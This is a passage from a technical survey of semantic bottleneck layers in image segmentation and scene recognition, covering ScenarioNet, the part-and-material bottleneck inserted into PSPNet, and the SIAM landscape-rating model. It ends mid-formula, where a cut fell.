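# Semantic bottleneck layers in image segmentation and scene recognition

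## What a semantic bottleneck is

A semantic bottleneck is a narrow layer in the middle of an image-recognition network. Each of its outputs represents a named concept, such as "wheel", "skin" or "metal", and the layers after it use only those outputs. An ordinary network has thousands of intermediate values that nobody chose, and most of them have no name. In 2018 and 2019, several groups replaced these with a short list of named concepts so that an engineer could check the evidence behind a given answer.

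Three systems from those years are the main examples. *ScenarioNet* (Daniels and Metaxas, 2018) classifies scenes using groups of objects that tend to occur together. *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output* (Losch, Fritz and Schiele, 2019) inserts detectors for object parts and materials into a network that labels street scenes. *Semantically Interpretable Activation Maps* (Marcos, Lobry and Tuia, 2019) uses attributes such as "ocean", "rugged" and "wire" to predict how beautiful people find a British landscape.

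### Networks, channels and tasks

All three systems are convolutional networks, which pass an image through a sequence of layers. The data in each layer form an array with a height, a width and a depth. The depth is three in the image, for red, green and blue, and grows to hundreds or thousands in later layers. Each slice through the depth is a channel, a grid with one number per location. To produce a channel, the network slides a small block of weights, called a filter, across the previous layer, takes a weighted sum at each position and usually sets negative results to zero. The number at one position is an activation, and the whole grid is the channel's activation map. A high value at the lower left of the map means that something in the lower left of the image matched the filter.

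The grids get coarser from layer to layer, while each number in them depends on a larger patch of the image, called its receptive field. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Long, Shelhamer and Darrell, 2014) describes a network whose final positions are 32 pixels apart but each depend on a square 404 pixels wide. A channel named "wheel" may therefore respond at one position because of something some distance away in the image.

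A 1×1 convolution has a filter one position wide, so it combines the channels at each location without using neighbouring locations. With 1,024 input channels and 70 output channels, it computes 70 different weighted sums of the same 1,024 numbers at each location, using the same weights everywhere. Long and colleagues used one with 21 outputs to score 21 classes across the image. A linear detector for "metal" that runs over a whole picture has the same form, which makes the 1×1 convolution the simplest way to build a bottleneck.

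Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as "road" or "bicycle", to every pixel. Scene recognition assigns one class, such as "kitchen" or "coast", to the whole image, and landscape rating assigns it one number. A network that gives a single answer per image has to combine the values within each of its maps at some point, for instance by averaging them or by giving some positions more weight than others.

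### The definition

Written as a formula, a network with a semantic bottleneck computes

output = downstream(bottleneck(upstream(image))).

The upstream layers turn the image into the usual unnamed channels. The bottleneck turns those into a small number of concept channels, each trained to match labels that people have supplied for its concept. The downstream layers compute the prediction from the concept channels. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general form as f(g(x)), where g maps an input x to k concepts and f maps the concepts to a prediction. Its term "concept bottleneck" covers the same idea for any kind of input.

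There must be no path around the bottleneck. If two images produce the same bottleneck values, they must get the same output, however different they look. A single link that bypasses the bottleneck, from an early layer to a late one, would break this rule, and segmentation networks often have such links. Long and colleagues added one to their network because early layers preserve fine spatial detail, and it raised their score by three points. Losch and colleagues chose their host network (the trained network that receives the bottleneck) partly because it processes its layers in sequence. Marcos and colleagues compare their design with an earlier method that split a network's activation map into named components plus a remainder, which their own design does not have.

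The formula specifies how information flows through the network, but not what the activations represent. The activation for "metal" is a continuous value, so it might encode information about the image other than whether metal is present. This problem is known as leakage.

Marcos and colleagues want an explanation to be both simple enough to read and faithful to the network. The network's computation is complex, so a simple explanation added from outside will tend to be unfaithful. If the explanation is a layer of the network, they write, it "contains all the information being used to produce the result". They note that a narrow layer's limited capacity may reduce accuracy, but they reported only a small decrease. Losch and colleagues said they had recovered state-of-the-art performance with tens of channels instead of thousands, and *ScenarioNet* claimed to give understandable evidence for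 every decision, with results similar to those of much larger networks.

These claims were bold for the time, because earlier results had left the impression that readable concepts reduced accuracy. Koh and colleagues recount that researchers had built concept-based recognisers for faces and animals as early as 2009, but that end-to-end networks, which learn every step from pixels to answer by training on the final task, soon outperformed them.

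### What it is easily confused with

Many networks use concept labels without having a bottleneck. A common design trains one network to predict both the concepts and the final answer, with the concept labels providing an extra training loss. This can improve accuracy. In Koh and colleagues' experiments on 200 bird species, a classifier that also learned attributes such as wing colour got 16.2% of birds wrong, against 17.5% for one that did not. But the network does not compute the species from the predicted attributes, so changing the predicted wing colour by hand does not change the predicted species, and a correct list of attributes does not prove that the classifier used them. Another variant feeds both the predicted concepts and the image into the final stage. The concepts then affect the answer, but the final stage can also use information directly from the image, so the concepts alone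 do not show what the answer is based on.

Another approach is to leave the trained network unchanged and look for concepts in it. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this for whole layers at a time. For each channel, they found the activation level that only 0.5% of locations exceed and marked those locations. They then compared the marked areas with the areas labelled for each of 1,197 concepts in a large image collection. They counted a channel as a detector for a concept if the shared area was more than 4% of the combined area.

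That is a low bar, but a network can perform well without having channels that meet it. Bau and colleagues took a layer of 256 channels and replaced them with random mixtures of one another, using a rotation that a later layer can undo exactly. The network's discriminative power stayed the same, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, had already searched an object-detection network for 105 labelled parts and found only 34, often weakly, even though they allowed several filters to act together and corrected the position of each detection. If channels match named concepts this unreliably on their own, there is a case for making them match. A dissected network also differs from a semantic bottleneck because its unnamed channels still feed the output,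 so the named ones never account for all of it.

Designs with an interpretable layer whose meanings are learned are the hardest to distinguish from semantic bottlenecks. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) describes a network that computes its output as a sum of terms θᵢ(x)·hᵢ(x), where hᵢ(x) is the strength of concept i in the image x and θᵢ(x) is the concept's weight for that image. The network learns the concepts itself, as a sparse code from which it can reconstruct the image, and people then examine the training images that activate each element most. For handwritten digits, one element seemed to correspond to diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens. The network also computes the weights from the raw image, which creates a second path from image to output, although a training penalty keeps the weights from changing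 abruptly between similar images.

The network in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) has no such second path. It scores an image by its similarity to learned prototypes, ten per bird species, and the final layer receives only those scores. Each prototype is tied to a patch of a real training photograph but has no name, so a user who sees two similar patches has to work out whether they match in colour, shape or something else.

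Losch and colleagues fix the list of concepts in advance because, they argue, nothing guarantees that people can interpret learned concepts. This is reasonable, but somebody has to choose the concepts and find labels for them, whereas Chen and colleagues need no part labels. Evidence that fits none of the chosen concepts is also not supposed to reach the output. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola have a similar ideal. They would take concepts from experts where experts can provide them, and learn concepts otherwise. The field still makes these distinctions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) separates explanations added after training from networks that are interpretable by structure, and lists concept-based and prototype-based designs as separate families of the latter.

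### Where the idea came from

Losch and colleagues trace their approach to Object Bank, an image representation that predates the dominance of deep networks in the field. *Object Bank* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2010) ran 200 ready-made detectors for things like sailboats, bears, water and sky over each image at 12 scales. It divided each resulting map into 1, 4 and 16 cells and kept the strongest response in every cell, which gave about 50,000 numbers per image. A simple linear classifier then identified the scene from these numbers alone. The detectors were fixed beforehand, without regard to the scenes to be classified.

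On a set of 67 indoor scene types, this gave 37.6% correct, against 26% for the best earlier method. On an easier set of 15 scene types, it only matched the best earlier method. Li and colleagues also tried detectors with the same structure but random weights. These did clearly worse, so the gain did not come just from having many numbers. When they replaced the detector outputs with the objects that people had identified in the images, accuracy on a set of nine scene types reached 90%, which suggests that knowing which objects are present helps a great deal in identifying the scene.

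Object Bank already placed named detectors between the image and the classifier, but it was far from narrow and was not part of a larger network. Losch and colleagues trained their detectors on the internal channels of a strong existing network and fed the outputs back into that network.

Marcos and colleagues took their structure from another line of work, in which a program uses a list of a class's attributes to recognise that class without any training pictures of it. The phrase "semantic bottleneck" appeared in *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks* (Bucher, Herbin and Jurie, 2018), which replaced the image with a caption and a short series of questions and answers. The paper reported a 5% loss in labelling the contents of images and a 10% gain in retrieving similar ones. The bottlenecks discussed from here on consist of channels rather than text.

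### How the results are measured

Pixel accuracy, the obvious measure for segmentation, is the share of all pixels that get the right label, so common classes dominate it. In a street scene, a network that labels road and buildings well can miss every pedestrian and lose almost no accuracy.

The usual replacement for pixel accuracy is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. The intersection over union for a class is the number of correctly labelled pixels divided by the number of pixels that are predicted or truly that class. mIoU is the average over all classes, with each class weighted equally. Both false alarms and misses lower a class's score, so *A Survey on Deep Learning-based Architectures for Semantic Segmentation on 2D images* (2019) calls intersection over union more informative than pixel accuracy.

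Suppose a network correctly labels every pixel in a 1,000-pixel image except 20 pixels of a person, which it labels as part of the building behind.

| Class | True pixels | Predicted pixels | Correct pixels | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600/600 = 1.00 |
| Building | 380 | 400 | 380 | 380/400 = 0.95 |
| Person | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0/20 = 0.00 |

Pixel accuracy is 980/1,000, or 98%. The mIoU is (1.00 + 0.95 + 0.00)/3, or 65%. The same mistake lowers pixel accuracy by 2 points and mIoU by 35. With 19 classes the effect is smaller, but missing one class completely still lowers mIoU by more than 5 points.

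The two measures can move in opposite directions because, as Losch and colleagues point out, the standard training loss rewards correct pixels, not overlap. mIoU is also not very sensitive to errors in fine outlines. When Long and colleagues reduced perfect label maps to one eighth of their resolution and enlarged them again, the blurred maps still scored 96.4%.

Landscape ratings need other measures. Root mean square error is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and true scores. It gives extra weight to large errors, so errors of 0, 0 and 3 points give 1.73, although their average is 1. Kendall's τ measures only order. It is the share of image pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly, so if there are no ties, a τ of 0.6 means that 80% of pairs are ranked correctly.

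Average precision measures how well a detector finds a concept. All images are ranked by the detector's score. At each image that contains the concept, precision is the share of images so far that contain it, and average precision is the mean of these shares. If two of five images show an ocean and they rank first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. Random ranking gives an average precision of roughly the concept's frequency, so a low value for a rare concept can still be far better than chance.

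### The datasets

Cityscapes contains 5,000 finely labelled and 20,000 coarsely labelled images of street scenes, with labels for 19 classes. Losch and colleagues evaluate on 500 validation images. Broden+, a successor to the collection used in Network Dissection, combines several datasets and labels 351 object parts and 26 materials at the pixel level. SUN Attributes describes whole scenes by their properties, and Marcos and colleagues use about 14,000 of its images and 33 of its attributes. They also use 200,000 images from ScenicOrNot, which contains photographs of places in the United Kingdom that volunteers rated for beauty from 1 to 10.

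SUN RGB-D has roughly 10,000 indoor images with depth measurements and labelled objects. ADE20K has more than 20,000 indoor and outdoor scenes in which annotators outlined the objects and many of their parts. MIT Indoor 67, where Object Bank improved most on earlier methods, has 15,620 images of 67 kinds of indoor place.

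## How part and material channels were put into a street-scene segmenter

Losch and colleagues started with a network that already labelled street scenes well, cut it open after one of its layers and rejoined the two pieces through 70 named channels. The procedure in their July 2019 paper has three steps:

1. Take a host network trained on Cityscapes.
2. Freeze it, and train linear detectors for parts and materials on the output of one intermediate layer, using labelled images from Broden+.
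3. Insert the detectors as the only route to the downstream layers, and retrain those layers on Cityscapes. The upstream layers and the detectors stay fixed.

They also considered training a network from scratch with an extra loss at the bottleneck. Balancing the losses would have required particular care, so they modified a trained network instead.

### The host network

The part and material channels were put into PSPNet, a segmentation network that Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network*. They designed it to make better use of context, because earlier networks relied so much on local appearance that they could label a boat on a river as a car. PSPNet came first on the Cityscapes benchmark.

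Most of PSPNet is a ResNet-101, a deep network first trained to classify images. It turns the picture into 2,048 channels, with one position for every 8×8 block of pixels. A "pyramid" module then averages each channel over the whole image, and separately over the cells of a 2×2, a 3×3 and a 6×6 grid. A 1×1 convolution reduces each of these four sets of averages to 512 channels. The module enlarges them to the size of the ResNet's grid and stacks them on its 2,048 channels, giving 4,096 in total, half of which describe the surroundings of a position. Two final convolutions reduce these to 512 channels and then to 19 class scores.

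A ResNet consists of residual blocks, which add their input to what they compute from it: B(x) = F(x) + x. Information could therefore bypass a bottleneck inside F, but not one between blocks, where there is only one array of channels. PSPNet also has a side branch for an additional training loss, but Zhao and colleagues discard it during prediction, and Losch and colleagues did not use it in retraining.

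### The 70 concepts

Losch and colleagues wanted a list of concepts long enough for good segmentation and short enough to inspect. They thought finding the best list might be impractical, so they selected one by hand. From the 377 parts and materials in Broden+, they first dropped things like furniture and domestic appliances, which left 162. They then dropped others, including concepts related to animals, which left 59 parts and 11 materials.

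| Group | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Person (14) | leg, head, torso, arm, eye, ear, nose, neck, hand, hair, mouth, foot, eyebrow, back |
| Car (9) | window, door, wheel, headlight, mirror, roof, tail light, windshield, bumper |
| Van (6) | window, door, wheel, headlight, tail light, windshield |
| Bus (6) | window, door, wheel, headlight, mirror, roof |
| Building (5) | window, door, roof, shop, wall |
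| Train (5) | head, headlight, coach, head roof, coach roof |
| Bicycle (4) | wheel, handle, saddle, chain |
| Motorbike (3) | wheel, headlight, handle |
| Lamp (3) | arm, shade, bulb |
| Truck (2) | wheel, windshield |
| Sky (1) and road (1) | cloud; crosswalk |
| Materials (11) | brick, fabric, foliage, glass, metal, plastic, rubber, skin, stone, tile, wood |

(The list printed in the paper omits neck, bus roof and train coach, but its plots of individual channels include them.)

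The chosen concepts exclude any object at the same level of description as the Cityscapes classes. A "car" channel would add little to an output that is already "car" and would only "shift the segmentation task to an earlier layer". The detector would have to solve the original problem, and later layers could simply copy its answer. A channel for a car's wheel instead gives a possible reason for the label "car".

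The rule still lets in some information about object classes, because every part in the list belongs to a particular object. Wheels, for example, have six separate channels, for cars, vans, trucks, buses, bicycles and motorbikes. A detector that separates car wheels from bus wheels must already distinguish cars from buses to some extent. With a single "wheel" channel, the downstream layers would have had to identify the vehicle from other evidence. The original Broden collection had more general labels. Bau and colleagues describe a pixel on a cat's leg that carries the separate labels "cat" and "leg".

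The list is also uneven. People have 14 parts, trucks have two, and some Cityscapes classes, such as traffic signs, have none. The network has to recognise a sign from materials like metal and whatever else the other channels pick up. In *Semantic Bottlenecks*, the journal version of the work, Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021) mention mirrors, columns, stairways and doors as objects they might have added. Most of these were already in the list as parts of something else, or were labelled only in very different scenes, such as mirrors indoors.

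### Training the detectors

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding*, assembled Broden+, a dataset of 57,095 images, to train one network on scenes, objects, parts, materials and textures. The part labels come from ADE20K and Pascal-Part. The material labels come from OpenSurfaces, where several materials in an image may be unlabeled. Xiao and colleagues merged labels that had too few examples, so "stone" includes concrete. A high value for "stone" on a concrete wall therefore matches the training labels.

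The detectors themselves are very simple. Let x be the list of numbers that the host produces at one location. In the notation of the 2021 paper, slightly simplified, the bottleneck computes

parts(x) = W₁x + b₁

materials(x) = W₂x + b₂

bottleneck(x) = [parts(x), materials(x)]

where the square brackets mean that one list follows the other. W₁ has 59 rows and W₂ has 11, one for each concept, and b₁ and b₂ hold one constant per concept. These are two parallel 1×1 convolutions whose outputs the network concatenates.

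After the pyramid module, x has 4,096 entries. The part detectors have 59×4,096 weights and 59 constants, or 241,723 parameters, and the material detectors have 11×4,096 weights and 11 constants, or 45,067. Together they have 286,790 parameters and reduce the 4,096 numbers at each location to 70.

In training, a softmax turns the scores of each group into probabilities that add up to 1. If the label at a pixel is concept k and the scores are a₁, a₂ and so on, the loss is

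−log( exp(aₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ) ).

The loss falls as the score of the correct concept rises above the others. This suits concepts that exclude one another, but a pixel on a car door can be both "car door" and "metal". If all 70 concepts shared one softmax, these two would compete, and their scores could not both exceed 0.5. Losch and colleagues therefore gave parts and materials separate losses, so that both scores can approach 1. Concepts within the same group still compete, such as the parts "head" and "eye" where they overlap.

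The softmax is used only to compute the loss. The detectors pass their raw scores to the rest of the network, because Losch and colleagues found that the network segmented much worse with the softmax in place. These scores can be negative and have no upper limit.

### Joining the pieces

The convolution after the bottleneck was built for 4,096 input channels, so Losch and colleagues replaced it with one that accepts the bottleneck's 70. Adding a layer to expand the 70 channels back to 4,096 might have given the network more computing power than the original, making the two harder to compare. After the pyramid, the new convolution has 3×3 filters and 512 outputs, so the replacement reduces the number of weights from 9×4,096×512, or about 18.9 million, to 9×70×512, or 322,560.

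Losch and colleagues then retrained the new convolution and every layer after it. In 2019, they trained the detectors for 5,000 steps on Broden+ and the downstream layers for 10,000 steps on Cityscapes. In 2021, they used 5 passes through Broden+ and 60 through the 2,975 finely labelled Cityscapes training images. That year they also applied the same construction to a second street-scene network, MS-OCRNet.

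### Six positions

In 2019 Losch and colleagues tried the bottleneck at six places in PSPNet, with one bottleneck per network. *pspnet.py*, a third-party implementation of PSPNet, has layers of the same widths and can be used to count what comes after each place.

| Position | Channels entering | Detector parameters | Layers that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 128 | 9,030 | 33 residual blocks, pyramid, 2 convolutions |
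| Block 2 | 256 | 17,990 | 30 residual blocks, pyramid, 2 convolutions |
| Block 3 | 512 | 35,910 | 26 residual blocks, pyramid, 2 convolutions |
| Block 4 | 1,024 | 71,750 | 3 residual blocks, pyramid, 2 convolutions |
| Pyramid | 4,096 | 286,790 | 2 convolutions |
| Penultimate | 512 | 35,910 | 1 convolution |

After block 1 the network has computed only a few layers of local features, and it is hard to see how a detector that takes a weighted sum of them could pick out a bus mirror. The bottleneck is also hardly narrow after either of the first two blocks, because each grid position there corresponds to at most 4×4 pixels, or 48 colour values, so 70 channels hold more numbers than the image. The 70 channels hold fewer numbers than the image only from block 3 onwards, where each position corresponds to 8×8 pixels, or 192 colour values.

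Placing the bottleneck late in the network gives the detectors better features but makes it less clear where their evidence comes from. After the pyramid, half of the input consists of averages over larger regions, up to the entire picture, so a "car wheel" score can rise because the whole scene looks like a road. In their own network, Xiao and colleagues attached the material detector to the finest feature map, reasoning that materials depend on local appearance, and the part detector to a combination of maps from several levels. A single bottleneck has to detect both parts and materials from the same layer.

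### Learning parts from other photographs

The detectors are trained on Broden+ and never on Cityscapes, which has no labels for bumpers or rubber. *Semantic Bottleneck Layers*, a short workshop version of the work by Losch, Fritz and Schiele, gives this lack of labels as the reason for keeping the host fixed while the detectors train. Once in place, the detectors are frozen too, so the street-scene loss cannot change what a channel such as "skin" learned to detect on Broden+.

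The drawback is that the detectors also cannot adapt to streets. Losch and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the images of the original Broden collection are mostly out of domain for Cityscapes. The upstream layers had last trained on streets but then had to supply features for photographs of other places. A detector could do well on Broden+ and poorly on a wet road at dusk, and the three steps include no check that would reveal this. Losch and colleagues also labelled parts in 100 Cityscapes images that year to measure how well the channels match their names there.

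The detectors do not have to be frozen when labels are missing. In *Contextual Semantic Interpretability*, a follow-up to the landscape model, Marcos, Fong and colleagues (2020) also had concept labels on one set of images and final labels on another. They first trained the attribute detectors alone, then retrained the whole network with a batch from each set at every step, giving the final task a small weight so that the attributes would not deteriorate. This lets the detectors adapt to the new images, but it also lets the final task change what they detect. Freezing seems more cautious for a network whose main appeal is that its channels mean what they are called.

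### The part that still has no names

In the same paper, Marcos and colleagues also object to the decoder. They grant that the bottleneck reduces accuracy only slightly, but argue that the relationship between concepts and output is difficult to study because "a highly non-linear decoder" turns the bottleneck's channels into a segmentation.

How much one concept affects a class score can depend on the values of other concepts. Suppose a downstream channel computes max(0, wheel + metal − 3). If "metal" is 0, raising "wheel" from 1 to 2 has no effect, but if "metal" is 2, the same change raises the result from 0 to 1. In the network with the bottleneck after the pyramid, each set of class scores depends on 70 concepts at nine neighbouring positions, and these 630 values pass through 512 unnamed channels of roughly this kind. With the bottleneck after block 4, the values also pass through three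 residual blocks, each with three convolutions on its main path, and the whole pyramid module. An engineer can see that "wheel" and "metal" are high and that the network predicts "car", but not how those values led to the prediction.

The objection hardly applies to a bottleneck in the penultimate position, where only a 1×1 convolution follows. The score for each class is then a weighted sum of the 70 concept values plus a constant, so the downstream part has 70×19 + 19 = 1,349 parameters, which would fit on a few printed pages. But the network with this bottleneck was the least accurate of the six, and Losch and colleagues did their error analysis on the one with the bottleneck after the pyramid.

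The 2019 landscape model also had a linear final step, and Marcos and colleagues acknowledge its weakness, which is that an attribute counts for the same amount whatever else is in the picture. Their 2020 model tries to get around this with small groups of attributes that count only when they occur together. Later work has mostly preferred simple final steps. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026), which Schiele co-wrote, includes the 2021 paper among the original concept bottleneck models, but describes the final predictor of such models as usually simple, and often linear and sparse, so the street-scene networks are unusual by that standard.

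The objection is right about what one can learn by reading the 70 values, but it is weaker against experiments, since an engineer can set "wheel" to zero and rerun the downstream layers without understanding them. Losch and colleagues also proposed, as future work, putting several bottlenecks into one network to see at which stage the evidence for a concept disappears or starts to conflict with other evidence. That would shorten the stretches of the network without named channels, though the layers between two bottlenecks would still be ordinary deep network layers.

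## How scene networks were routed through attributes and object groups

A scene network gives one answer per image, so it needs much less processing after the bottleneck than a street-scene segmenter does. In ScenarioNet and in the landscape model of 2019, the final prediction depends on a single weighted sum of the concept values. The two models differ mainly in where their concepts come from. ScenarioNet derives them from object labels, while the landscape model uses attributes that other researchers had already defined and labelled.

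### Finding scenarios in a table of objects

Daniels and Metaxas (2018), in *Scenarios*, start from a table A with one row per object and one column per training image. An entry is 1 if the object is in the image and 0 otherwise, so the table does not record the object's location. They keep only objects that appear in at least 1% of the training images, which leaves 55 objects for SUN RGB-D, 193 for ADE20K and 166 for MIT Indoor 67.

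They then look for a small number of "scenarios", sets of objects that often occur together, from which they can rebuild the table. A bathroom might break down into {shower, bathtub, shampoo}, {mirror, sink, toothbrush, toothpaste} and {toilet, toilet paper}. An object can belong to more than one scenario. For example, a screen can be a computer monitor in a scenario with a keyboard and mouse, or a television in one with a remote control and cable box.

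The method approximates A by the product of two smaller tables, W and H. W has a row per object and a column per scenario, and an entry near 1 means the object is important to the scenario. H has a row per scenario and a column per image, and an entry near 1 means the scenario is present in the image.

Ordinary matrix multiplication does not quite suit this. If a sink belongs to two scenarios and an image contains both, the product WH has a 2 where the table has a 1. A Boolean product avoids the problem by counting an object as present if at least one of the image's scenarios contains it. But a Boolean factorisation allows only zeros and ones, so an optimiser cannot improve it in small steps. Daniels and Metaxas therefore let the entries of W and H take any value from 0 to 1 and replaced the Boolean product with

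min(WH, 1 + 0.01WH).

This equals WH for values up to about 1. Above that, it grows only a hundredth as fast, so the sink's value of 2 becomes 1.02. A flat cap at 1 would be simpler, but it would give the optimiser no gradient for entries above 1.

The full objective, which they call pseudo-Boolean matrix factorisation, is to choose W and H so as to minimise

‖Ω • (A − min(WH, 1 + 0.01WH))‖² + α₁‖WᵀW − diag(WᵀW)‖² + α₂‖W‖₁ + α₃‖H‖₁.

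Here • multiplies two tables entry by entry, ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries, ‖ ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries, and the three α values set the strength of the penalties.

The first term measures how badly the scenarios reproduce the table. Its weights Ω make rare objects count for more. The weight is 1 if an object is absent from an image and 1 + log(number of images / number of images that contain the object) if it is present. The 2018 formula labels the last count ambiguously, but a later version makes it clear. With natural logarithms, an object found in 1% of the images has a weight of 5.6 and one found in half of them has a weight of 1.7. The objective squares these weights along with the errors, so missing the rare object adds about 31 to the term, missing the common one adds about 3, and including an absent object adds 1. Without the weights, a factorisation could score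 well by getting the common objects right and leaving out most of the others.

The α₁ term compares every pair of scenarios. For each pair, WᵀW contains the sum of the products of their object weights, which is zero if they share no objects. The term therefore discourages near-duplicates, but it also penalises scenarios for sharing any object, which conflicts with the idea that a screen can belong to two scenarios. The factorisation can still share an object if that improves the reconstruction enough.

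The last two terms push small entries to zero, which shortens the list of objects in each scenario and the list of scenarios in each image. Daniels and Metaxas also wanted these terms to make W and H nearly binary, but they are not ideal for that because they pull an entry of 0.9 down as hard as an entry of 0.1. *A Dynamic Data Driven Approach for Explainable Scene Understanding* (Daniels and Metaxas, 2022) replaces them with ‖W − W²‖ and ‖H − H²‖, with the squares taken entry by entry. These are zero only when every entry is 0 or 1. The revised objective also penalizes each scenario's total strength across all images, which can remove a whole scenario and so helps to choose how many to keep.

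The factorisation loses information even with perfect object labels. In their 2018 experiments, Daniels and Metaxas found that each added constraint, particularly the extra weight on rare objects, made the reconstruction worse, but they considered the error tolerable.

### From the image to the scene class

A new photograph has no object labels, so a network has to estimate its scenarios from the pixels. Daniels and Metaxas took VGG-16, a standard image classifier, and replaced its last layers with a "scenario block" that works in three steps:

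1. Average each of the 512 final channels over the image, which gives 512 numbers.
2. Compute a weighted sum of these numbers for each scenario, and pass it through a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
3. Classify the scene from the scenario values by multinomial logistic regression, which computes one weighted sum per scene class and turns the sums into probabilities.

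Daniels and Metaxas used 25 scenarios for 15 scene classes from SUN RGB-D, 70 for 31 classes from ADE20K, and 70 for the 67 classes of MIT Indoor 67. For MIT Indoor 67, the block has 70×(512 + 67) = 40,530 weights. The VGG-16 layers they compare it with have 4,096×(4,096 + 67), or about 17 million.

The scenarios in ScenarioNet are a bottleneck because the scene classifier takes only the scenario values as inputs. In 2020, Marcos and colleagues wrote that the final decision does not necessarily depend on the detected scenarios, because ScenarioNet predicts them jointly with the scene. This seems to confuse how ScenarioNet computes its predictions with its last stage of training, in which it learns the two tasks together.

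Each weight in the logistic regression links one scenario to one scene class. A large positive weight makes the scenario strong evidence for the class, and a large negative weight makes it evidence against the class. In the 2022 version, Daniels and Metaxas multiply the weight by the scenario's value to get the scenario's contribution to a particular image's score. The network can also produce a rough map for each scenario by applying the weights from step 2 to the 512 channels before averaging the channels.

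Training has four stages. Daniels and Metaxas first learn W from the object labels, then train the network to predict the scenario values, then train the scene classifier with the rest of the network frozen, and finally train everything together. They recommend starting from a network that already classifies scenes and adjusting only its last few convolutional layers.

Training the scenario layer requires no scenario labels. Its loss combines the predicted scenario values with W and compares the result with the image's object labels. After every four rounds of updates to the network, the procedure holds the network fixed and adjusts W to fit the network's current predictions, which are noisier than the original H. In the last stage, the scene labels also influence W, so an object can gain or lose importance in a scenario if that helps classify scenes.

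Only about a fifth of the training images in MIT Indoor 67 have object labels, and these labels are noisy and unevenly spread over the classes. For this dataset, Daniels and Metaxas learned the scenarios from the labelled images and then trained the scene classifier on the full training set.

The 2022 version can also learn new kinds of scenes later. Daniels and Metaxas had in mind a robot that turns a camera in an unfamiliar room and asks a person for help if it doesn't recognize the room. For each new scene class, the system learns additional scenarios from images of that class alone, appends them to W as new columns and trains a new branch of the network to detect them. The existing scenarios don't change. To combine several views of a room, the system takes each scenario's highest value across the views.

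### In what sense a scenario has a name

A scenario is a list of named objects, each with a weight, but the scenario itself has no name. One in the 2022 paper is {mirror, sink, soap, soap bar, towel, towel rack}, which a reader would probably call "washbasin". People choose and label the objects, and the factorisation groups them. ScenarioNet therefore falls somewhere between a bottleneck with a fixed list of concepts and a network that learns its own concepts, which people then have to interpret.

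A high scenario value is also less specific than a high value for "skin". Daniels and Metaxas intended a scenario to count as present even when some of its objects are missing, so a high value for the washbasin group does not imply that there is a towel. Their practical reason for using groups was that many objects in a room are small and have few training examples, so individual detectors for them perform badly. Groups are easier to recognise, and the 2022 paper calls the resulting explanations less fine-grained but more trustworthy.

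To check whether the groups made sense, Daniels and Metaxas showed 30 scenarios to 20 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Going by the most common answer for each scenario, 74.1% were meaningful, 11.1% might be meaningful but did not match expectations, and 14.8% were meaningless. (These percentages fit 20, 3 and 4 scenarios out of 27, so three seem to be missing from the count.) In the meaningless ones, the factorisation had often added one or two unrelated objects to a sensible group or merged two sensible groups. Daniels and Metaxas thought that slightly more scenarios might fix this.

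In another test, 15 people saw only the most influential scenarios of a scene, with their scores, and picked the scene class from four options. The most common answer was right for 98% of 50 scenes. The test was fairly easy, because the network had classified all 50 scenes correctly and the three wrong options were random. The result still suggests that people can usually make sense of a list of object groups, even if one in seven groups looks meaningless on its own.

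### SIAM and its weighted maps

The 2019 landscape model, Semantically Interpretable Activation Maps (SIAM), uses concepts that already have names. Marcos and colleagues selected the 33 SUN attributes they considered relevant to scenicness, the beauty rating of a landscape. The upstream part of the model, a ResNet-50 that is shallower than the ResNet in PSPNet, turns a 500×500-pixel image into 33 maps, one per attribute, with 15×15 positions each. The model uses only the central 11×11 positions, to reduce distortions near the border.

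The SUN labels record whether an image contains an ocean, for example, but not where it is. To train the maps, SIAM therefore averages each map to a single number, passes it through a sigmoid and compares the result with the label for the whole image. The position of a high value in the "ocean" map is a by-product of the convolutional network's layout, and it can be wrong even when the predicted label is right.

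The predicted rating is

y = b + Σᵢ wᵢ Σₚ Tᵢ(p)·Aᵢ(p),

where Aᵢ(p) is the value of attribute i at position p, Tᵢ is a learned template with one weight for each of the 121 positions, wᵢ is a weight for the attribute as a whole and b is a constant. Multiplying wᵢ into the template leaves one number per attribute and position. The whole step from attributes to rating then has 33×121 = 3,993 weights and one constant, and it can be drawn as 33 small pictures.

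Marcos and colleagues published these pictures. "Hiking", "rugged", "ocean", "still water" and "ice" raise the rating almost wherever they appear, while "metal", "glass", "wire", "transport" and "dry" lower it. For some attributes, the position matters. "Farming", for example, raises the rating somewhat in the lower half of the image but lowers it in the top third.

Marcos and colleagues gave each attribute two templates without negative entries, one that adds to the rating and one that subtracts from it. The difference between the two is equivalent to one template with positive and negative entries. Both templates start with the same value everywhere, so that random initialisation doesn't give any attribute an advantage.

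The templates have no constant term, which is meant to ensure that an attribute affects the rating only if the network has detected it. But in the model as the paper describes it, undetected attributes can also affect the rating. The maps enter the formula as raw scores, before the sigmoid, and a raw score of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half. An attribute that is clearly absent would have negative scores and contribute with the opposite sign, so the absence of wires could raise a landscape's beauty rating. That may well be reasonable, but a large contribution does not always indicate that the attribute is in the picture.

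### Training on two sets of images

SIAM learns attributes from 11,414 SUN images and ratings from 150,000 ScenicOrNot images. No training image has both kinds of label, so there are two separate losses. For an image from SUN, the loss is

L_SUN = −(1/33) Σᵢ [āᵢ log aᵢ + (1 − āᵢ) log(1 − aᵢ)],

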